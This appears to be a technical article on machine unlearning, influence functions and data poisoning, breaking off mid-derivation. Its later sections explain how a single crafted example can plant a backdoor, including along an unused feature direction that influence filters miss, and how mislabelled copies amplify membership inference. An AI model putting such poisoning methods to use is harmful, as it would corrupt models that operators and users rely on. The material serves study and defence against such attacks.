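# Crafted training examples that disrupt machine unlearning, and how sensitive models are to single training points

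## Unlearning, poisoning and what an attacker can control

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain examples. Computer scientists took it up because deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and retraining from scratch can be slow and very expensive. Much of this work assumes that whoever requests a deletion is honest, but a smaller literature drops that assumption. Someone who contributes training data can design examples so that removing them later is very expensive for the operator, damages the model or activates a hidden behaviour. They can also design examples that continue to affect the model after removal. How much harm these examples do depends on how strongly the model responds to single examples and how the unlearning method computes its correction.

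### How a model depends on its training data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, for which the usual symbol is θ. Training chooses their values by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction for one example lies from the right answer. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, give the goal in its standard form, as a search for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all N training examples:

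$$\hat{\theta} \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is one example, an input together with its correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss on it. Dividing by N does not change where the minimum is, so we can treat the objective as a plain sum with one term per example. Unlearning an example means reaching, or coming near, the minimum of the same sum without that example's term.

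The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual examples usually aren't zero, but they sum to zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the loss curves. A single example's gradient can shift the minimum much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply.

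A model with a single parameter illustrates both. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is smallest at the mean, θ = 5, where the four gradients are 3, 1, 1 and −5. Each example adds 1 to the curvature, so the Hessian of the total loss is 4. Deleting the 10 leaves gradients that add up to 5 and a curvature of 3, so the minimum moves down by 5/3 to about 3.33, the mean of the remaining numbers. Deleting one of the 4s moves it up by only 1/3.

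That arithmetic is exact because the loss is shaped like a simple bowl. Such a loss is convex, which means that any minimum is as low as the loss goes. Deep neural networks don't have this guarantee, and Alkhatib and colleagues note that training one ends only near a point where the gradient is zero. The starting values and the order of the data are also random, so two runs on the same examples can end with different parameters.

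### Why operators delete data, and what they compare the result with

The main legal pressure comes from Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national regulators. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for demanding deletion, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. People use this right more than most other data rights. In 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations apply it, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (January 2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, includes erasure among the rights of people whose data are used to develop an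 AI system.

The law is less settled on what the right to erasure requires of a trained model. In *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, a report for *China Science Daily* by the journalist 王 (2026), a researcher gives the example of a model that has learned to connect a person with a birthday. Because the link is stored in the parameters, the model may repeat the date after the user has deleted the chat that contained it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the legal and technical literature and found that most writers regard full retraining as the most compliant remedy, but that there is disagreement about whether anyone can insist on it. The survey quotes Juliussen and colleagues, who hold that Article 17 gives a legal basis for such a request. CNIL, however, accepts that the very high cost of retraining may in principle justify a refusal.

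*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons for unlearning besides privacy, including copyright and outdated or incorrect data in fields such as healthcare and navigation. An operator who discovers tampered training data will also want to remove its influence without discarding the model, so unlearning can be a defence against attackers as well as something they can exploit.

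Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out the formal definitions. The training set D splits into a forget set F, whose influence is to go, and a retain set R, which holds everything else. Because training involves chance, it yields a distribution of possible models and not one fixed result. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution that retraining on R would produce. Approximate unlearning only has to come within some tolerance of it, under a stated measure of distance. One common measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

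$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning; when they are small, nobody can reliably tell from the model which procedure made it. Approximate methods that come with a proved bound of this kind go by the name of certified removal.

Alkhatib and colleagues reject the retrained model as the standard for unlearning, for three reasons. First, models with similar parameters can behave differently. For example, if a model computes a·b·x and a is very large, a tiny change in b changes the output a great deal. Second, an operator could forge a training record to "prove" that certain data was not used. Third, a retrained model may still produce the unwanted output, because it can generalise from the remaining data. Yoon and colleagues respond to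 the third point by distinguishing deleting data from blocking an output. If the retain set contains the same information, a model that repeats it has not failed to delete anything, and blocking that output is a separate goal.

Alkhatib and colleagues have the stronger argument when a person wants a private fact never to appear. But crafted examples are hard to study without the retrained model as a comparison, because it separates two sources of harm. If retraining on the retain set would leave the same damage, the cause is the remaining data or the loss of the removed data. Otherwise, the cause is the shortcut the operator took to avoid retraining.

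### The main ways to unlearn

Retraining from scratch on the retain set is exact by construction. A variant that uses less compute splits the data into disjoint shards and trains one model on each, so deleting an example requires retraining only the model that saw it.

Influence-based methods start from the trained parameters and apply a correction. As in the four-number example, the correction is the gradient that the deletion leaves unbalanced, divided by the curvature. This calculation relies on an influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one example were absent. *Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, describes certified methods that typically combine a correction of this sort, a Newton update, with random noise that masks the remaining error.

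Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by repeatedly updating the model to increase its loss on the forget set, until it does badly on those examples. Yoon and colleagues would not call this unlearning, because it lowers the probability of certain outputs without any general guarantee that the result will match a retrained model. It is still commonly classed as an approximate unlearning method. A gentler alternative is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the retain set alone so that the influence of the forget set fades.

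Zhang and colleagues tested how closely unlearning shortcuts match retraining. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, after altering one class so that models would learn little from it. They then unlearned that class by several methods and tried to recover it by making limited changes to the parameters. During recovery, the models unlearned by influence-based methods or gradient ascent behaved quite differently from the retrained model, and only those unlearned by fine-tuning stayed close to it. They called the forgetting shallow. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, notes that most theoretical work on unlearning covers convex losses and low-dimensional models, which leaves out most modern networks.

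Deleting a lot of data can harm a model's performance even without an attacker. Grasshoff and colleagues describe "catastrophic unlearning", in which performance may fall exponentially as the operator removes more data. An operator who sees accuracy drop after a large batch of deletion requests therefore cannot immediately conclude that someone caused the drop deliberately.

### Poisoning, backdoors and what the attacker knows

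Data poisoning means altering or adding training data to change how the trained model behaves. Liu and colleagues distinguish untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which produces a particular mistake, such as a face-recognition system misidentifying one person. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in some of the training examples. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves when the trigger appears. The trigger can be a visible sticker in a photograph or a change too faint for a person to notice.

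Poisoned data is a demanding test for unlearning because it affects how a model behaves, which has little to do with memorised text. A model may still respond to the trigger even if it cannot reproduce any poisoned example.

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its design, parameters, training and unlearning algorithms, and data. A grey-box attacker knows only some of these. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs to queries. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same three categories for attacks on machine learning in general.

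What an attacker knows about a model is separate from what they control. Someone who knows nothing about a model's internals may still have supplied a hundred of its training examples, and one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues classify as black-box depends on planted training data. For an operator, an attack that works only with white-box access is mainly useful as a measure of how bad things could get, while one that needs only queries and a deletion form is a more practical worry.

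### Where an attacker can act

An attacker's earliest opportunity comes before training, when the operator collects data from users, customers or the open web. The attacker can add examples whose only purpose is to cause problems when they are later unlearned. Liu and colleagues call attacks that need this step "preconditioned".

After training, the attacker can choose which examples to have deleted. A contributor with many genuine examples in the training set can do this without any tampering, by picking the ones whose removal would most damage the model. Deletion is also the last step in preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker plants two groups of examples and asks for only one to be deleted.

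The attacker can also alter the examples in the deletion request, if the operator trusts the submitted copies. In one black-box attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker queries the model to see how it responds, then makes small changes to the examples in the request. When the operator unlearns the altered copies, the boundary between classes moves closer to data that should have stayed unaffected, and the model begins to misclassify that data. An operator who still has the training data can catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the submitted and stored examples, but Alkhatib and colleagues observe that the owners of deployed models often no longer have complete access to the original data. The check also can't detect planted examples, because they were in the training set.

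Liu and colleagues also catalogue privacy attacks, in which an attacker compares the model before and after a deletion to learn what the deleted data contained. These attacks extract information without changing the model. Attacks that disrupt a model or its maintenance have four broad aims, and full retraining protects against only some of them.

| Aim | What the attacker arranges | Would retraining on the retain set avoid the harm? |
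|---|---|---|
| Cost | Examples whose deletion pushes the operator out of cheap updates and into full retraining | No; the retraining is the harm |
| Accuracy | Planted examples, a damaging choice of genuine ones, or altered requests that spoil predictions on other data | Yes, if the harm comes from an error in the update; no, if the model needed the deleted examples |
| Hidden behaviour released by deletion | Poison together with camouflage examples that cancel it, then a request to delete the camouflage | No; the poison is still in the retain set |
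| Effect that survives deletion | Poison whose influence an approximate update fails to remove | Yes, provided the forget set contains all the poison |

Unlearning is usually judged by how closely the resulting model matches one retrained on the retain set. Under a camouflage attack, retraining on the retain set produces the attacker's poisoned model, so even an unlearning method that matches it perfectly is no defence. A closer match would help when the operator has deleted the poisoned examples but they still affect the model.

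### How far unlearning is in use

Large-scale services do not yet routinely rely on unlearning. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (April 2026) judged that existing methods have significant scaling limits and are not yet suitable for routine deployment in large production systems. Mazhar and Galhotra's *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, calling unlearning an emerging practical alternative to retraining, but it treats the testing of deployed models as an unsolved engineering problem. According to 王, delegates at a computer-vision conference in Sweden in September 2026 most often asked the developer of a new unlearning method when anyone would use it.

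Some AI developers have promised more from unlearning than the evidence supports. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports that developers assure musicians they can remove their songs from a model later, and quotes the campaigner Chris Castle's warning that a contract to remove works does not show that an existing model has forgotten them. Passing standard tests may not show this either. In a controlled study described in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

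For now, attacks on approximate updates therefore mostly target methods that large operators have yet to adopt. Camouflage, by contrast, needs no unlearning algorithm, but it does need an operator who honours deletion requests and eventually retrains on the remaining data. Regulators already encourage this. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that CNIL allows operators to retrain periodically and so satisfy many requests at once.

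## How much one training example can change a model

The direct way to find out how much an example matters is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and compare the results. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect. One can measure it in the parameters, in the loss on a test example, or in how often the model gets a test example right. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, use the third measure. Because training involves chance, they define the influence of example i on example j as a difference between two probabilities:

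$$\Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D)}[h(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D \setminus \{i\})}[h(x_j) = y_j]$$

Here A is the training procedure, D is the training set, and h is one of the models the procedure can produce. When i and j are the same example, the difference is that example's self-influence, which is how much more often the model gets the example right because the example was in its training set.

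Measuring how much each training example changes a model would take at least one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large model. Influence functions estimate the change from the trained model, without retraining it.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The trick is to give an example slightly more weight instead of deleting it outright. We add ε times its loss to the average training loss and look for the new minimum:

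$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

With ε at zero, this gives the ordinary trained model $\hat\theta$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression has to be zero. The gradient of the average loss was zero at the old minimum, and the Hessian H is the rate at which that gradient changes, so after a small parameter change Δ it is about HΔ. The extra term contributes about $\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Setting the sum of the two to zero and solving for Δ gives the influence function:

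$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/N. The estimated change in the parameters is therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 from the previous section show how accurate this estimate is. H is now the curvature of the average loss, which is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is −5. The estimated change in the minimum from deleting the 10 is −5/4, but the true change is −5/3. The method underestimates the change because it divides by the curvature of all four examples, when only three remain. For a mean of N numbers, the true change is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, so with thousands of ordinary examples the difference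 hardly matters.

The chain rule turns a change in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

If the result is positive, deleting z makes the model worse on the test example. The formula is a straight-line approximation and can be very inaccurate when one training example has a large effect on the model. If the test value in the same example is 3, its loss is 2, and the formula gives a drop of 2.5 from deleting the 10, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. The actual drop is about 1.94.

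A third version covers an attacker who changes an example's features and leaves it in the training set. Replacing z with an altered copy amounts to taking weight 1/N off the original and putting it on the copy, so the effect depends on the difference between their gradients. For a small change δ to the features x, that difference is about $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$, and the loss on the test example changes by about

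$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The expression in front of δ is a list with one entry per feature. For an image, an attacker can use it to see which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the test loss fastest.

Koh and Liang identified two factors that make a training example influential in logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. Crafted examples exploit both factors. The first is the example's own loss. Points that the model fits poorly have more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters. The second is the inverse Hessian, which they describe as the resistance of the remaining data. That resistance is weak in directions where the other examples vary little.

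### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Learning theorists ask a similar question about the training procedure as a whole. A procedure is stable if removing or replacing one example changes its output only slightly. They took this up because it helps to explain generalisation: a stable procedure does about as well on new data as on its training data. Its definitions differ in how much they average. Hypothesis stability needs only a bound β on the expected change in loss over random training sets and test examples:

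$$\mathbb{E}_{D,z}\,\big|\ell(z,\theta_{D}) - \ell(z,\theta_{D\setminus i})\big| \le \beta$$

Uniform stability, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proposed in 2002, is much stricter. The bound must hold for every training set, every removed example and every test example. Some important methods meet it, including several that use regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), but the guarantee usually relies on a limit on the size of the inputs.

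That limit matters a great deal when an attacker is involved. In the four-number example, deleting one number moves the mean by 0.83 on average and by 1.67 at most. But someone who can add any number can move the mean as far as they want. For example, adding 1,005 moves it from 5 to 205. The worst case must therefore cover every example a contributor could submit, a much larger set than the examples already in the data. It must also cover the inputs on which the attacker will later use the model, because an average over typical inputs won't reveal a backdoor.

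### How accurate the estimates are for deep networks

The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model that has reached the minimum. The estimates are good when these assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST image dataset and removed the 500 most influential examples one at a time. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

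Theory supports this for small groups of examples too. Kleiman and colleagues adapt a result from statistics that, under certain conditions, bounds the error of the estimate by a constant times the square of the fraction of the data removed. The effect is roughly proportional to that fraction, so for small deletions the error is much smaller than the effect. However, the constant depends on bounds on each example's gradient and curvature. An attacker who plants an example with an enormous gradient can make the constant so large that the guarantee is of little use.

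Deep networks violate the assumptions even without an attacker. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network (2,616 parameters) that had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, although they measured the actual changes by continuing to train from the existing parameters rather than retraining from scratch.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews the evidence and names two large sources of error in influence functions. They describe a model that restarts from the trained parameters, and they assume that training reached an optimum. They predict the results of retraining from scratch poorly. They are better at approximating the result of raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the model's parameters and outputs close to what they were,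 which seems more like an approximate unlearning update than like retraining. An operator who uses influence functions to predict the effect of a deletion may therefore predict the effect of an approximate update fairly well, but not that of retraining.

Other recent papers report the same weakness. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes the mismatch to the convexity assumption and cites evidence of errors even in simple single-layer networks. *IMU* (2025) builds an unlearning method on influence functions, but it also summarises experiments by Basu and colleagues in which the accuracy of influence estimates depended on a network's architecture, depth, width and regularisation.

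The effect of a single training example is hard to measure because chance differences between training runs can change a prediction more than leaving out the example does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examines a small network trained on data about concrete. When the researchers left out single examples and compared predicted with actual outputs, the correlation was close to zero. It rose when they averaged over many runs with different random seeds. Ordinary examples therefore do have effects, but a single training run may not reveal them. A crafted example needs a much larger effect, because the attacker usually gets only one run.

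Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether influence functions at least point to the right kind of training data for language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or stated a chosen fact. They then picked test cases that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, and counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the relevant group. For sentences like "There are few cars", the share reached 86%. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the share never exceeded 35%.

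Many of the "wrong" sentences were still related to the test case. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned just one of its two entities, for example Paris without France. The test measured relevance, didn't measure whether the scores predict the size of a leave-one-out effect, and used a single random seed. Still, the results suggest that influence scores are useful for finding candidate sentences but much less reliable as proof that a particular sentence caused an output.

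### One altered image

Koh and Liang also used the formula for altered features to attack an image classifier that told dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, a large network already trained on other images, and trained only its last layer on 900 images of each animal. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to change the classification by altering one training image too slightly for anyone to notice. In each attempt, they repeatedly adjusted the training image in the direction given by the formula and retrained the last layer.

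Altering one training image flipped the model's prediction for 335 of the 591 images, or 57%. Altering two raised the share to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Each of these attacks targeted a single image and used its own altered training set. Another test targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, and altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

The frozen layers explain much of this. Training only the last layer is the same as fitting a logistic regression to the network's features, so the problem is convex and the influence formula is reliable. The frozen layers also amplify the alteration. The altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in the network's features. The last layer therefore received in effect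 a very different example, and the earlier layers could not adapt to it. If the whole network had been training, the features would have shifted as well, so we cannot infer from this result how well the attack would have worked.

The experiment's setup also limits how far the 57% generalizes. The attacker knew the model, the training data and the test image. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder with more training examples, since it works by making the model overfit in a direction in which the data vary little. They also required the altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. This makes the change invisible, but it also means that an ordinary 8-bit image file couldn't store it, so the attacker would have to control the numbers that go into training. The experiment is best seen as an early demonstration that an accurate classifier can still depend heavily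 on single examples.

### A backdoor from one example

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025, revised 2026), Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove that an attacker who has seen none of the training examples can plant a backdoor with a single poisoned example. In earlier theoretical results, the attacker had to either poison a substantial number of examples or know the clean data exactly.

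The attacker does need some general information: the number of training examples N, a bound R on the length of any clean input, the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its regularisation strength C, and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs. To attack a linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model. To attack a neural network, they need a bound on how quickly its output changes near the poisoned example.

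The proof is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. The classifier has a weight vector w, and it assigns an input x to class +1 if $w^\top x$ is at least zero and to class −1 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)} \max\!\big(0,\;1 - y\,w^{\top}x\big)$$

The attacker picks a random unit vector u and submits a single example, $x_p = r\,u$, with the label +1. The attack works only if r is large enough.

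In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between u and every clean example is below some small number τ, so no clean example has a component longer than τR along u. At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of training examples, in which each has a weight of at most C. An example on which the output falls short of the required margin of 1 gets the full weight C. Suppose that the poisoned example is one of these. It then adds Cr to the component of w along u, and the clean examples can cancel at most CNτR of that. The output on the poisoned example would be at least $Cr(r - N\tau R)$. But this is greater than 1 whenever

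$$r > \tfrac12\left(N\tau R + \sqrt{N^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

and that contradicts the assumption. An example of this length therefore forces the classifier to fit it, whatever the clean data look like.

The trigger is the poisoned example multiplied by B and added to an input. The clean part of the output is at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total is never negative. The classifier therefore assigns every input with the trigger to the attacker's class.

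The required length can be very large. For 1,000 clean examples with 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, τ must be about 0.16 for a 99% chance that all of them stay below it. The theorem then requires an example nearly 160 times as long as R, which any check on input size would catch.

The requirement is much weaker if the attacker knows a direction that the clean data do not use, such as a pixel that is always black or a form field that never changes. Then τ is zero and the attacker needs only $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, however many clean examples there are.

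Poisoning along an unused direction u also leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged. We can split w into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it. The clean examples have no component along u, so their losses depend only on the perpendicular part, while the poisoned example's loss depends only on the part along u. By Pythagoras's theorem, the penalty is also a sum of one term for each part. Training therefore fits the two parts separately, and the perpendicular part is the same as it would be without the attack. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an extra feature to their data and setting it to zero for every clean example. On 100 test examples, the clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

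In this case, the poisoned example has a leave-one-out effect of zero on every clean input, even though retraining without it would remove the backdoor. A search for influential training examples that measures only their effect on clean test data would miss it.

When the clean data do use the direction, the theory gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how much one poisoned example among many can add to the expected error on clean inputs. The extension to neural networks covers only networks without bias terms, with very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. Many networks in practical use don't meet these conditions.

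The experiments covered seven data sets, including spam detection, phishing websites, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers attacked linear models and networks with three or five hidden layers. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example made the model put every triggered test input in the attacker's class. Accuracy on clean data mostly held up but dropped modestly in some cases. The poisoned examples could be much shorter than the theorem requires. For the spam data, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice measurements from Parkinson's patients, they were no longer than the longest clean example. The triggers were easier to spot. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so a triggered input would look nothing like a normal photograph.

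Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave out detection, so they do not test whether an outlier filter would remove the poisoned example before training or reject the trigger afterwards. Their result shows that one example can be enough in principle, but an operator who checks input size has a good chance of stopping the cruder versions. It is less clear whether this check would catch an example in an unused direction, because such an example can be small, although a nonzero value in a field that is otherwise always zero should be easy to notice if anyone looks.

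### Examples that hardly matter

Most training examples have much less effect. In December 2025, Kleiman and colleagues looked for examples that a model could do without. They estimated each example's influence in several ways for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for SQuAD, a set of questions about short articles. They then removed the examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model, and tested it on the removed examples. If it still got those right, it had presumably learned what it needed from the rest.

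Choosing examples with the best estimate made it possible to remove about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and about 8,000 examples from SQuAD, with negligible loss of accuracy. The removable images were mostly of planes, cars, ships and trucks, which are easy to recognise, and less often of cats, deer and horses. CIFAR-100 has fewer images in each class, so each one matters more and fewer could be removed.

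They propose using this to speed up unlearning by leaving examples with negligible influence out of the forget set. Dropping such examples from both the forget set and the retain set cut the running time of three leading unlearning methods by up to about half. When they deleted whole classes from CIFAR-10 and trimmed only the forget set, the average time fell by 14%, from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds.

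The slowest method of estimating the influence scores took about seven hours on one high-end graphics processor for CIFAR-10. At 20 seconds saved per deletion, it would take more than 1,200 deletions to save as much time as the estimate took. A faster method records the size of each example's gradient during training. This adds almost no computation, but an operator who did not keep those records can't use the method afterwards.

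The shortcut is reasonable for ordinary data but risky when contributors may be hostile. An operator who measures influence on clean test data would give a poisoned example in an unused direction a score of zero. The filter would then drop it from the forget set, and the backdoor would stay in the model despite the request to delete that example. Self-influence is a safer measure because the poisoned example strongly affects the model's output on itself. It also did better than influence on test data in Kleiman and colleagues' comparisons.

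### Making someone else's example more influential

An example's influence depends on the rest of the training data, so an attacker can also plant examples that make the model more sensitive to someone else's example. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Truth Serum* to break privacy. Their attacker wants to know whether a particular example was in the training set, a task known as membership inference, and therefore needs the model to behave as differently as possible with and without that example.

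Tramèr and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour classifier to explain how an attacker can make a prediction depend on a single training example, the target. The classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the k most similar training examples, where k is odd. The attacker plants k − 1 copies of the target, half with the right label and half with the same wrong one, plus a slightly different copy that also has the wrong label. If the target is in the training set, it casts the deciding vote and the classifier is right. If it isn't, the slightly different copy decides and the classifier is wrong. Planting only correctly labelled copies would make the target matter less, because the model would learn it whether or not the original was in the training set.

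A similar trick works on deep networks, although they do not count votes. The attacker plants several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to predict that label, so the genuine example becomes an outlier and has a much larger effect on the parameters. This is the first of Koh and Liang's two factors, that a higher loss brings more influence. For one photograph of a ship, the model's confidence in the label "ship" was at least 99.98% before the attack, whether or not it had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, the confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% if the genuine example was in the training set and from 0% to 2.4% if it was not.

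Tramèr and colleagues tested 250 random targets from CIFAR-10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on images outside the training set, the test recognised 7% of the images in it. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised this to 59%. The effect was largest for the images that had been hardest to detect. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The copies must all carry the same wrong label. When the researchers gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-alarm rates than it did without poisoning.

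The study measures how the target affects the model's output on the target. It does not show that deleting the target would disturb the model's other predictions, which an attacker would need to make someone else's honest deletion request disruptive. But it establishes that a person's data can be unremarkable when they contribute it and highly influential by the time the model is trained, through no action of their own.

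### Examples built to leave a trace

Privacy auditors test whether a model leaks information about its training data. They create test examples, called canaries, add some of them to the training data, and check whether they can tell from the finished model which ones it trained on. A canary with a more detectable effect on the model makes the audit more sensitive, so auditors have begun to optimise canaries for this. Their results indicate how much deliberate design can increase the effect of one example.

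In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) prepare 1,000 canaries, include each with a probability of one half, and train the model once. Training on one canary may also change the model's output on another, so the researchers start with training images that have a high estimated self-influence and little influence on each other. They then adjust the pixels to strengthen each canary's own effect on the model, while penalizing canaries that the network represents similarly.

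The table gives the share of included canaries that their test detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Guessing would score 0.05.

| Type of canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, simpler training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random images with a wrong label | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Optimised canaries | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The random images were almost undetectable, which fits the finding that an ordinary example's effect is not visible in a single run. Optimisation helped on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it added very little over the older method of changing the label. How the model was trained mattered more than either. When it was trained without random image crops and flips and without averaging the parameters over time (last column), the test caught every mislabelled or optimised canary. Results from a minimal training recipe can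 therefore greatly overstate a crafted example's effect on a more carefully trained model.

A canary can be easier to detect when the model isn't also trained on 999 others. Dagréou and colleagues also tested a single canary, optimised with Yaghini and colleagues' OptiFluence method, over 1,288 training runs. The detection rate was 0.72, but this is not strictly comparable with the figures in the table because it counts runs for one canary.

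An example can be optimised without access to the exact model that will train on it. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised canaries on a small network with ordinary training. These canaries still beat standard ones on larger networks, even when those networks were trained with differential privacy, which deliberately limits the effect of each example. An attacker who knows only roughly what kind of model an operator uses could probably prepare influential examples on a smaller substitute.

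## Why an unlearning update can enlarge an example's effect

Retraining without an example removes exactly the effect that the example had on the model. An unlearning update removes an estimate of that effect, calculated from the trained parameters. Too small an estimate leaves some of the example's influence in the model, while one that is too large can move the model further from the retrained one than it was before the update.

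### Two update formulas

Let g be the gradient of the planted example's loss at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. One step of gradient ascent unlearning adds a multiple of g, and the multiple s is the step size:

$$\theta_{\text{ascent}} = \hat\theta + s\,g$$

The influence step multiplies g by the inverse of H, the Hessian of the total training loss:

$$\theta_{\text{influence}} = \hat\theta + H^{-1}g$$

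This is the deletion estimate from the previous section. The factor 1/N is gone because H is now the Hessian of the sum of the losses, not of their average.

In *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive the ascent step from the influence step by dropping the inverse Hessian, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. They warn that without the inverse Hessian the update may "over-forget" the deleted example, and that abnormal gradients can distort the update.

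### What an ascent step does to the retained loss

The size of the error is easiest to work out when the loss on the retain set is quadratic. Its Hessian $H_R$ is then the same everywhere, and it has a single minimum $\theta_R$, the retrained model. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the retained loss and the planted example's gradient sum to zero. The gradient of a quadratic loss is its Hessian times the distance from the minimum, so

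$$H_R(\hat\theta - \theta_R) + g = 0, \qquad \hat\theta - \theta_R = -H_R^{-1}g$$

This is the model's displacement from the retrained model before the deletion. The ascent step adds sg to it:

$$\theta_{\text{ascent}} - \theta_R = (sI - H_R^{-1})\,g$$

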